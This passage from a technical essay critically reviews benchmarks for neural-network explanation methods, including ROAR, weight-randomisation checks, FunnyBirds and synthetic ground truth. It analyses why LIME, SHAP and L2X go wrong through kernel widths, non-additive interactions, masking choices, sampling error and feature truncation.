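*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to resolve this ambiguity with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR deletes a share of the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. It repeats this for larger shares, with five training runs for each explainer and share. Because the new networks are trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained information. On artificial data, accuracy didn't fall until the share reached 75%, when ROAR began to remove informative features.

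But as *GANMEX* (2020) notes, ROAR trains and tests a series of new networks, so it indicates whether an explainer finds the key features of the dataset rather than those that one particular network used. For example, the beer network might base its score for look on "delicious". If an explainer correctly identifies that word and ROAR deletes it, a new network can learn to use "ruby red-amber color" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then count the correct explanation as a failure. More generally, when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until ROAR has deleted all of them.

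*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. With the rankings from DeepSHAP and two gradient-based explainers, accuracy stayed the same until 70% of the pixels were removed. This may mean that the rankings were poor, or that the remaining 30% of the pixels were enough to learn the task from scratch. The result doesn't show which pixels the original network used.

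ROAR also seems to favor blurry explanations. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two explainers with smooth maps did slightly better than the rest, and a third matched them once its map was smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurriness in ROAR and in a related score, ROAD. Another problem is that the deleted pixels differ from image to image, so the new network can learn to recognize a dog, for example, from the shape of the gap.

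### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes the check that Camburu compared with her own. The check replaces a network's weights with random numbers all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time with the others left unchanged. The explanation should change, because the weights contain everything the network has learned. For example, the gradient of the linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient-based explanation changes with the weights.

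LIME seems to meet this requirement. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with the words that people had marked as important in sentence pairs from SNLI. LIME's agreement with people was 0.465 out of 1 for a trained BERT model and 0.264 for BERT models with random weights, slightly below the 0.297 of a random ranking. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that a SHAP variant for neural networks also responds to randomized weights.

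But passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because reversing all of an explainer's rankings wouldn't change the result. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every explainer compared passed the version that randomizes all the weights. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Two gradient-based explainers passed the check on these images, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

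### Birds with missing parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) kept the original network and instead made images with missing parts familiar to it. They generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images of cartoon birds. Every bird has a neutral body and five parts, with 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. They picked 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random as species.

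Some training images show birds without certain parts. The correct answer for these images gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts. If three species share the visible tail and feet, for example, each gets a third. Because Hesse and colleagues render the images themselves, removing a beak reveals the background behind it rather than leaving a black patch.

They define the ground truth for a part as how much the network's score for the species falls when that part is missing. To test an explainer, they add up its weights within each part and compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between the totals and the true drops. The explainer's "correctness" is the average of $(1+\rho)/2$ over the test images, so 1 is perfect and a random ranking gets about 0.5.

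Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explainers, including LIME but not SHAP. LIME found the set of parts that mattered about as well as Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, but its weights didn't show the relative importance of those parts well. All the explainers were weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the explainers are unreliable or one number per part is too simple a description of the network.

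### Redundant parts

Another possibility is that the ground truth itself is too simple. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes a network that processes each part separately. Suppose a network adds 4 to the score for a species if it sees the right tail, the right beak or both, adds 1 for the right feet, and ignores the wings and eyes. Then the two standards differ:

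| Part | Drop when it alone is missing | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| tail | 0 | 2 |
| beak | 0 | 2 |
| feet | 1 | 1 |
| wings | 0 | 0 |
| eyes | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0, so an explainer that computed the Shapley values perfectly would get 0.5, no better than chance.

FunnyBirds makes such redundancy likely. Its 50 species are picked at random from 2,592 combinations of parts, and each species has 21 possible neighbors that differ from it in exactly one part. There is about a two-thirds chance that none of a species' neighbors is among the other 49. If none is, any four of its parts are enough to identify it, and the training target stays the same whichever single part is missing. A perfectly trained network's probability for that species would not drop when any one part was removed. The drops that serve as ground truth would come from the network's imperfections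 or from changes in its raw score that don't affect the probability.

FunnyBirds has a separate completeness score that partly avoids this problem. One of its components compares the parts an explainer picks with every set of parts sufficient to identify the species, and uses the best match. If the tail and the beak are each sufficient, an explainer that picks either one can score well.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

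Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the FunnyBirds approach to three other kinds of data:

- For silhouettes, they reduced each bird to a white shape on black. Without color, some species looked alike, which left 47. The target model was a ResNet50 with newly trained final layers.
- For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance of each point from a fixed center, which gives up to 1,251 steps. To remove a wing, they removed it from the image and traced the outline again. The target model passes the series through a large number of random filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier.
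- For tables, each example has three features between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The class is 1 if $0.5\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_1)+0.25\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_2)+0.125\sin(\frac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. The target model is a small neural network, and the ground truth for a feature is the change in output when the feature decreases by one step.

The models' F1 scores were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues correctly argue that a mediocre model is not a problem, because the ground truth describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions are right. In the time series, however, removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, so later points move to other steps. The fixed center keeps the distances comparable but doesn't prevent this shift, and the model's output may change because of the shift as well as the missing wing.

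Explanations were compared with the ground truth in up to three ways. Overlap is the amount of weight that the explanation and the ground truth share, from 0 to 1. Separation measures how well the explanation distinguishes important locations from random ones, where 0.5 is chance. Divergence is 0 when the explanation and the ground truth are identical and grows as they differ.

| Data | Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Best other explainer |
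|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | overlap | 0.293 | 0.342 | 0.380 (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients) |
| Silhouettes | separation | 0.932 | 0.848 | 0.573 (RISE) |
| Silhouettes | divergence | 1.217 | 1.551 | 1.895 (DeepLIFT) |
| Time series | overlap | 0.442 | 0.007 | 0.522 (RISE) |
| Time series | separation | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.709 (RISE) |
| Time series | divergence | 0.907 | 5.315 | 0.790 (RISE) |
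| Tables | overlap | 0.560 | 0.601 | 0.980 (gradient) |
| Tables | divergence | 3.806 | 2.315 | 0.092 (gradient) |

On silhouettes, LIME is the worst of six explainers by overlap and the best by the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the high separation of LIME and KernelSHAP to the algorithm that divides the image into super-pixels. It isolates the bird from the background, so both explainers give the background little weight. That shows that they find the bird, but not that they know which of its parts matter. (The printed standard deviation of KernelSHAP's overlap, 1.210, is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. It equals the standard deviation of its divergence, so it is probably a copying error.)

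### Were LIME and KernelSHAP tested fairly?

On silhouettes, LIME used 1,500 masks per image and KernelSHAP only 25. KernelSHAP estimates one contribution for each super-pixel. The sum of these contributions is known in advance, so 25 masks can determine at most 26 of them. If an image has more than 26 super-pixels, many different explanations fit the data equally well. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't report the number of super-pixels, but with so few masks the result is weak evidence of what KernelSHAP can do.

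KernelSHAP's collapse on time series has a different cause. It treated each step as a separate feature, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think made it miss the dependence between neighboring steps. They also suspect the small set of reference examples they used to fill in masked steps. The first explanation is more convincing, because T-SHAP, a variant for time series, reached an overlap of 0.424 with the same kind of reference examples when it grouped the steps into windows.

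For tables, 25 masks are plenty, since there are only three features. But the ground truth and the explainers measure different things. The ground truth lowers a feature by 0.01, while LIME and KernelSHAP replace it with 0. Take the example (1, 0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class 1. The table shows how much the weighted sum falls under each kind of change:

| Feature | Value | Drop after one step down | Drop after setting it to 0 |
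|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.0028 | 0.18 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 0.0014 | 0.09 |

The sine curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a small step down from 1 has almost no effect. The test therefore ranks the first feature as the least important, with about 1% of the total, even though it is the most important when measured against a zero baseline. An explainer that measured importance perfectly against the zero baseline would fail the test. The gradient did well, with an overlap of 0.980, because it measures the effect of a tiny change, which is nearly how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the ground truth. Their conclusion that no explainer does well on all kinds of data may be true, but part of the variation comes from the definition of importance they chose for each.

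### Do removal scores agree with ground truth?

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four studies that agree many widely used evaluation measures are unreliable and unstable from one experiment to another, and they blame the lack of an external reference. For example, earlier tests that removed single pixels had favored ignoring the signs of the weights from Integrated Gradients. But when FunnyBirds removed whole parts of birds, using networks that had seen birds without those parts, ignoring the signs made the average score slightly worse.

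For text, Atanasova and colleagues ran a large comparison based on removal. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They then masked the words in order of importance, 10% at a time until all were masked, and calculated the area under the curve of the network's F1 score, as a percentage. A smaller area is better. "Shapley sampling" is an older way of estimating Shapley values, and "gradient" is again the length of a word's gradient vector.

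| Network | Explainer | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| BERT | Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| BERT | gradient | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Convolutional | LIME | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Convolutional | Shapley sampling | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Convolutional | gradient | 34.2 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| LSTM | LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
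| LSTM | Shapley sampling | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| LSTM | gradient | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| not stated | random ranking | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The gradient beats LIME and Shapley sampling in all nine cases, and Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explainers are the most faithful. But some of the numbers are hard to believe. The convolutional network has an F1 score of 73 on complete tweets, so an average of 65.8 means masking words in LIME's order barely lowered the score until near the end. Masking them at random lowered it more. Yet LIME's top words in these tweets agreed with the words people had marked much better than chance (0.74 against 0.57). It would be strange if removing the words that express the sentiment lowered the score less than removing random ones, so an error in the masking may be a better explanation. Shapley sampling and the random ranking also have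 the same value and standard deviation on BERT's sentence pairs, which suggests another copying error.

These results only partly agree with those from Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens. On BERT, the plain gradient does better than gradient × input in both tests. On the LSTM, gradient × input found more of the planted tokens in two-token shortcuts than the plain gradient did on most of the data, but it did much worse by the masking curves (49.5 against 38.3 on sentence pairs). The two groups used different data and trained different networks, so a more direct test of the curves would be to draw them for networks with planted tokens.

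Atanasova and colleagues also scored explainers on other properties, and different explainers scored best. LIME and Shapley sampling were among the best when the task was to infer the network's confidence from an explanation. LIME had the best average over all properties in two of the nine combinations of network and data.

### Training an explainer on the score

If a small deletion area and a large insertion area define a good explanation, we can train an explainer to achieve them. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) uses the two scores to train the target model. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, leave the target model unchanged and train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels.

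At each training step, Ra-NEM draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels, and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts the ranking to raise the target model's probability for its original prediction. The insertion score is this probability averaged over all values of k. L2X also selects k features using Gumbel noise, but it fixes k in advance and draws the features one at a time. Ra-NEM adds noise once to all the pixels' scores and takes the top k, which is fast enough for whole images.

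Møller and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and averaged the result over four image networks. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.343 for a gradient-based version of SHAP. It ranked first on three of the networks and fifth on VGG16. The scores depended heavily on the method of removing pixels. On one network, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with black pixels and 0.261 with blur, but it beat RISE and Integrated Gradients both times.

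Møller and colleagues can treat insertion and deletion as two forms of the same problem only because their formula for deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. Petsiuk and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels first, which makes redundancy matter. In the bird example, showing either the tail or the beak keeps the score high, so the other can rank low. Lowering the score quickly requires removing both, so both must rank high. A single ranking also requires that the best set of k pixels always contain the best smaller sets, an assumption that Møller and colleagues themselves call arguably unrealistic for many models.

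A high score is also weaker evidence for an explainer that was trained on that score. Ra-NEM may learn which fragments make the target model respond strongly, whether or not the model used them in the complete image. Møller and colleagues report good results on other measures too. Ra-NEM's explanations change little when noise is added to the image and a lot when the weights are randomized. To change ResNet50's prediction, they had to remove 17% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order and 24% in RISE's, but this is another removal test. They didn't test Ra-NEM on a network with planted features, where a fragment that merely triggers the right output would count as an error.

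## Why LIME and SHAP go wrong on neural networks

LIME and SHAP both approximate a network with a weighted sum of its input features, which they fit to the network's outputs on masked inputs. Because the sum doesn't match a neural network exactly, the weights depend on which masked inputs the explainer uses, how many there are, and how much each one counts in the fit. For a linear model, the sum is exact and the choice of masks makes no difference.

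Some of the resulting faults are estimation errors, which are gaps between the weights an explainer returns and those it would return after trying every possible mask. Using more masks makes these errors smaller. Other faults occur because the explainer estimates a different quantity from the one the user wants, and using more masks does not fix them. For example, SHAP estimates average influence, while the user may want the words that produced a particular score. The beer-review error rates include both kinds of fault.

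### LIME learns from heavily cut texts

LIME is meant to describe a network near one input, and the distance weighting decides what counts as near. According to the documentation of LIME, the default width for text is 25, with 5,000 masked versions per explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, explain what the 25 means. The code multiplies the cosine distance $D$ by 100 and gives a masked text the weight

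$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(100D)^2}{2\cdot 25^2}\right)$$

This is the square root of the weight that Ribeiro and colleagues' published formula gives for σ = 0.25. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which applies LIME to time series, contains the same square root.

If a masked review keeps a fraction $p$ of its distinct words, the distance is $1-\sqrt{p}$. For half the words, that is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and the weight is

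$$\exp\left(-\frac{29.3^2}{1250}\right)=\exp(-0.686)\approx 0.50$$

The published formula would give 0.25. Other cases work out as follows:

| Distinct words kept | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

LIME picks the number of words to remove at random, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, so it rarely removes only a few. For a long review, versions missing at most a tenth of the distinct words get only about a fifth of the total weight. The weighted average share of distinct words missing is about 30%.

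Under Camburu's four rules for film reviews, for example, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9 because it contains "very good", and "nice" plays no part. If one averages over all the masked texts that LIME could draw and ignores its small penalty on large weights, the default kernel width gives "good" a weight of 0.36, "nice" 0.26 and "very" 0.16. LIME therefore ranks "nice" above a word that the rule used. With a width of 10, "very" overtakes "nice". Neither ranking contains any estimation error. They differ because the two widths measure different things, and the default measures something closer to what SHAP does.

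Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 10 and a positive one above 20. Their model-specific results cover decision trees and linear models, so they don't show how often a weight changes sign like this with a neural network.

Narrowing the width, the obvious remedy, makes LIME's masks less informative. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) describes the two extremes for tables: a very large width gives a summary of the whole model, and a very small one leaves only examples right next to the input. Reducing the width for text from 25 to 10 lowers the average weight of a masked version from 0.50 to 0.23, so the same 5,000 masks contribute much less to the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau also derive how many masks guarantee a given accuracy. With $d$ distinct words and $\nu$ equal to the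 width divided by 100, the number grows with $d^9e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width, the exponential alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. The bound is much too pessimistic to use in practice, but it shows that long texts and narrow widths both make estimation harder.

### A weighted sum can't describe "not good"

The selector-predictor network with the handshake gives "not good" a score of 0.1, "good" 0.8, and a text with neither phrase 0.5. Masking the two words in every possible way gives four scores, which the table compares with SHAP's weighted sum:

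| Words left | Network's score | SHAP's sum |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| not good | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The Shapley values are −0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". "Good" raises the score by 0.3 on its own and lowers it by 0.4 after "not", so the two effects nearly cancel and the word seems almost irrelevant. These values are exact, so more masks wouldn't change them.

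No other choice of weights would fit all four scores. In any weighted sum, the outputs for "neither" and "not good" must add up to the same total as the outputs for "not" and "good", but here the totals are 0.6 and 1.3. If LIME counts all four texts equally, its best fit misses each score by 0.175.

An explainer could report a separate contribution for each pair of words, but a review of 140 tokens has 9,730 pairs. Explaining the network's log odds, the quantity that it converts into a probability at the end, takes less computation and removes some apparent interactions. Suppose that "lovely" and "crisp" each add 2 to the log odds. Starting from 50%, the first word raises the probability to 88% and the second only to 98%, so the words seem to interact, although their contributions to the log odds are equal. SHAP offers log odds as an option, and its documentation describes them as more naturally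 additive. They don't help with "not good", where "not" reverses the effect of "good".

### Why transformers don't add up their words

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that weighted sums suit transformers particularly badly. The attention weights with which a transformer averages its tokens' vectors always sum to 1. If a text only repeats the word "perfect", all the vectors are the same, and their average is that same vector. The output is therefore the same for one "perfect" as for five, whereas in a weighted sum each copy would have to add the same amount again.

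Leemann and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers, provided the network receives no information about word positions. Transformers normally do receive it, so the researchers also tested BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, gave each word a fixed weight, and drew the labels from the resulting sums. Small fully connected networks learned the sums fairly well. The transformers gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, regardless of the number of layers.

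The theorem doesn't rule out a good local fit, because it is about one formula for all possible texts. LIME and SHAP need only a formula that works for masked versions of a single text. LIME also removes all copies of a word together by default, so it never compares a version containing "perfect" once with a version containing it five times.

Leemann and colleagues propose an alternative called SLALOM, which gives each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$. The log odds of a text are a weighted average of its tokens' values:

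$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

SLALOM can give a word such as "the" a positive value and a very low importance, so the word matters on its own but hardly at all next to other words. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the network's new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

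But an average can't describe the negation either. If "not" alone is neutral and "good" alone is positive, their average must lie between neutral and positive, but the network's output for "not good" is negative. SLALOM is also harder to interpret, because it gives the user two numbers per token. It was also less reliable on Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

A poor numerical fit doesn't necessarily produce a poor ranking. Leemann and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance and scored the effect on the network, with lower scores being better:

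| Network | LIME | SHAP | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DistilBERT | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 | 0.230 | 0.042 | 0.050 |

The SLALOM figures come from its most accurate version, which combines the two scores into one. SHAP has the same average as SLALOM, 0.032, even though it implies a weighted sum that transformers supposedly can't represent. LIME did well on the two BERT models and badly on GPT-2. This test has the usual weaknesses of removal tests, but it suggests that the theorem explains errors in the size of the weights better than errors in their order.

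### Masked texts that nobody would write

Removing words at random turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that the network's outputs on such texts are unreliable. Training corrects a network's mistakes only on natural sentences. Two networks that agree on every sentence in the training data can give quite different outputs for "movie bad", and LIME and SHAP would then explain them differently.

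LIME's results can depend on which token replaces the masked words. In one of Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, LIME found noticeably fewer of the tokens they had planted when it used the mask token instead of the token for unknown words. The network and the texts were the same, so the difference came from how the network responded to the replacement.

LIME-LLM, by Mihaila and colleagues, uses a large language model to replace the masked words with fluent alternatives and leaves the other words unchanged. In half of the samples, the replacements are meant to preserve the network's prediction, and in the other half they are meant to push it toward a different class. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted sum as usual. It uses 20 samples per explanation, each of which requires a call to a language model.

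The LIME-LLM paper tests the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts in which people had marked the important words. The score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, which the paper reports as improvements over LIME of 34% and 135%. LIME must therefore have scored about 0.51 and 0.25. The 0.25 is suspicious, because reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.75, well above LIME-LLM's result. The signs of LIME's weights may have been wrong.

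LIME's settings may also have been wrong. Mihaila and colleagues describe 0.75 as the default width, but the documentation gives that number for tables, where LIME multiplies it by the square root of the number of columns. If they used 0.75 for text, removing a single word from a 20-word review would reduce its weight to about 0.003, so the altered reviews would have very little influence on the fit.

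The comparison measures plausibility, and LIME-LLM favors plausible answers by design because it preferentially masks words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Its texts are more natural, but replacing "terrible" with "great" measures the effect of reversing the sentiment rather than the effect of removing a word.

### How to fill in what is missing

SHAP also requires a choice about how to fill in missing features. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses a conditional average, over inputs that could really occur, but the software fills in each missing feature from a background dataset, regardless of the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two ways of filling in features agree only if the features are independent, which words in a review are not.

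Suppose that "ruby" and "red" always occur together, in half of all reviews. A network outputs 1 if a review contains "red" and 0 otherwise, and it ignores "ruby". For a review with both words, the two ways of filling in give these average outputs:

| Known words | Filled in independently | Filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| red | 1 | 1 |
| ruby | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

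With independent filling-in, "red" gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and "ruby" gets 0. With conditional filling-in, each gets 0.25 even though the network ignores "ruby", because the presence of "ruby" reveals that "red" is present too.

The independent values have the opposite weakness, because they depend on how the network scores reviews that don't exist. A second network could output $r+5(u-r)$, where $r$ and $u$ are 1 if "red" and "ruby" respectively are present and 0 otherwise. On real reviews $u$ always equals $r$, so this network gives exactly the same scores as the first. But a review with "red" and no "ruby" would score −4, and one with "ruby" and no "red" would score 5. The independent Shapley values are now −2 for "red" and 2.5 for "ruby", while the conditional values are still 0.25 each.

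The choice between independent and conditional filling-in depends on what the user wants to know. Independent filling-in is better for finding out which words enter the network's calculation, and therefore for testing faithfulness with planted features or the beer networks. Conditional filling-in would split the credit between a planted token and any word that tends to accompany it. It is better for finding out what each word reveals about the score, but it takes much more computation because it requires a model of how the missing features depend on the known ones for every set of features.

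Using a language model to replace masked words with fluent text can also hide a word's effect. If "red" is masked but "ruby" stays in the text next to it, the language model may well put "red" back, and masking "red" will then appear to have no effect.

Many disagreements between explainers may not mean that either one is wrong. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They attribute many such conflicts to different definitions of a missing feature, a baseline or a neighborhood, and recommend that researchers report these definitions with every explanation.

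### How many masks are enough

A review of 140 tokens, about the average in the beer-review test, has 2¹⁴⁰ subsets, or roughly 1.4 × 10⁴². SHAP's default number of masks, according to its documentation, is twice the number of features plus 2,048, or 2,328 for this review. LIME uses 5,000 by default, and Camburu used 10,000 for both.

The tiny fraction is less alarming than it looks. If the network really were a weighted sum, 141 suitable masks would determine all the weights exactly. Sampling matters because of what the sum fails to fit. Suppose that LIME's sum typically misses the network's output by 0.1, all masks count equally, and each word is present half the time. With $n$ masks, the random error in each weight is then roughly

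$$\frac{0.1}{0.5\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 masks, the error is 0.003, which is negligible for a word that contributes 0.3. But if a total of 0.4 is spread evenly over 140 tokens, each contributes about 0.003, and their order is mostly noise. Halving the error requires four times as many masks.

*Green LIME* (2025) says instability is the most common criticism of LIME, and explains that LIME draws new masks on every run unless the user fixes the random seed. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but not more accurate.

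Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured LIME's instability on BERT and two related transformers. They kept the texts and networks fixed, varied the number of masks from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts and 71.5% on IMDB film reviews. Longer documents gave less stable explanations. On IMDB, small changes in the number of masks altered the explanations substantially below about 4,000 masks, after which the explanations began to settle. Because these figures compare different sample sizes, they don't show how much two runs at the default would differ. Burger and colleagues also warn that earlier work overestimated LIME's instability by using only 500 masks.

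Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, creates even fewer masked versions, 100 by default. A text with more than 100 distinct words then has more unknown weights than masked versions, so many different explanations fit the data equally well.

The natural way to check KernelSHAP is to compare its results with exact Shapley values, but nobody can compute those for an arbitrary network and 140 tokens. Carmichael and Scheirer's test on sums of small networks comes close to this check for smaller problems, and SHAP's errors there were small. But the test compares only the totals for groups of features, so it can miss errors that cancel within a group.

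A direct comparison is feasible for short texts. A text of 15 tokens has 32,768 subsets, and a network that scores a thousand texts a second can score them all in about half a minute. KernelSHAP would use 2,078 masks by default. The comparison would give a real error rate for that network, although errors on texts of 140 tokens could be much larger.

kernelshap, a package for the programming language R, computes exact values for up to eight features by default. For more features, it combines exact calculations with paired sampling, which adds the opposite of every mask it draws. If one mask keeps "not" and removes "good", the opposite one removes "not" and keeps "good". To see why this helps, let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be 1 if two words are present and 0 otherwise. An interaction that requires both words contributes $z_az_b$ to the output. The difference between a mask and its opposite is

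$$z_az_b-(1-z_a)(1-z_b)=z_a+z_b-1$$

The product has disappeared, leaving a weighted sum that the regression can fit exactly. Pairing therefore removes the sampling error that two-word interactions cause, and it needs no extra runs of the network for the same number of masks. It doesn't make the single number for "good" in "not good" any more informative, and interactions between three or more words can still cause sampling error.

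### Ten features and many ties

Both libraries drop most features by default. LIME's text explainer fits weights for all the words, keeps the ten with the largest weights, and fits those again. If the user asks for six or fewer words, it adds them one at a time instead. KernelSHAP has also kept ten features by default since version 0.47.0. Earlier versions used a statistical rule, the Akaike information criterion, to decide how many to keep whenever they had sampled less than 20% of the subsets, which was always the case for a long review. A user who updates SHAP can therefore get a different explanation from the same code and network.

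In a review of 140 tokens, KernelSHAP now gives 130 of them a weight of exactly zero, so any order among them is arbitrary. This matters a great deal in a test that ranks every token, though not to someone who reads only the top five words. A relevant token that just misses the top ten can end up anywhere among the remaining 130, with an average of about 60 irrelevant ones ahead of it.

Ties may explain why LIME, when it made an error on the beer reviews, misplaced so many more tokens than SHAP and L2X did. The published description omits the number of features LIME kept. If it was ten, the number of misplaced tokens depends partly on how the test happened to order the ties.

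Dropping features also changes the contributions KernelSHAP assigns to those that remain, because the contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. If the ten strongest tokens should together contribute 0.3 and the other 130 should contribute 0.1, dropping the 130 raises the total for the ten to 0.4.

Both libraries let users keep all the features, but the explanation then contains many small weights that are mostly noise, and the fit needs more masks to estimate them. Counting ties as ties is a fairer solution for a test.

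By default, LIME treats all copies of a word as one feature, which also suits neural networks poorly. Both occurrences of "good" in "good color, not good taste" get a single weight, even if one raises the score and the other lowers it. The documentation recommends separate weights for each position when the classifier uses word order, as LSTMs and transformers do. With that setting, LIME replaces masked words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. This preserves the positions, but the placeholder probably never appeared in the network's training data.

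### Instability that comes from the network

An explanation can also change because the network's behavior has changed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists changes to the input, random sampling and the underlying model among the sources of LIME's instability, and notes that users often can't tell which one is the cause.

Burger and colleagues built an algorithm that replaces a few words in a text to change LIME's explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class. In a description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking, but the network still predicted peptic ulcers. The algorithm preserves only the class, so the network may have relied on different words after the change. A faithful explanation should then differ too, although Burger and colleagues treat the difference as a weakness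 of LIME.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to blame an explainer when its explanation of an image changes because the network has started treating the image differently. Researchers often test an explainer by adding a little noise to an image and checking that the explanation stays the same, assuming that the network still treats the two images alike. In one of the paper's examples, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 led it to misclassify 85%.

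One proposal is to compare explanations only for images that are close to the original and produce nearly the same output. Finding such images requires training a separate generator network for every image explained, which takes a lot of computation. A network can also give two similar inputs the same output for different reasons. For example, a network that scores beer reviews could give 0.9 to one review because of "delicious" and to a slightly altered one because of "ruby red", and the explanations should then differ.

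*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) isolates the network's effect on explanations more cleanly. It fine-tunes 200 copies of a language model with the same settings but different random seeds, which affect the order of the training data, the neurons temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final layer. It keeps only models with similar accuracy and texts for which they all predict the same class. It then explains the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network without random sampling. Any difference between two explanations of the same text must therefore come from the networks.

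The reverse experiment isolates the explainer's contribution by running LIME or KernelSHAP again with a new seed on the same network and text. Since only the seed differs, any change in the explanation is estimation error. The beer-review test also uses fixed networks and unaltered reviews, so instability in the networks can't account for the explanation errors in that test.

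## Why L2X goes wrong

L2X never queries the target model on masked inputs, so it makes different mistakes from LIME and SHAP. Its mistakes come from the choice of K and from what its selector and predictor networks learn.

### Choosing K in advance

Camburu set K to 23 for the network that scores appearance. If the network based a score on a single token, L2X would have to add 22 others. If it used 30, L2X would have to leave out seven.

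Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested L2X on artificial examples with eleven random numbers each. In one dataset, the sign of the eleventh number decides whether the class depends on the first two numbers or on the next four. Counting the eleventh, three numbers matter in half of the examples and five in the other half. The researchers tried values of K from 1 to 7 and kept 4, which gave the best accuracy. With K = 4, even a perfect selector must include an irrelevant number in half of the examples, which makes 12.5% of its selections wrong, compared with 22.0% for L2X.

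In another dataset, five numbers matter in every example and K was 5. L2X could have made a perfect selection, but 19.0% of the numbers it picked were irrelevant. The fixed K therefore explains only part of its errors.

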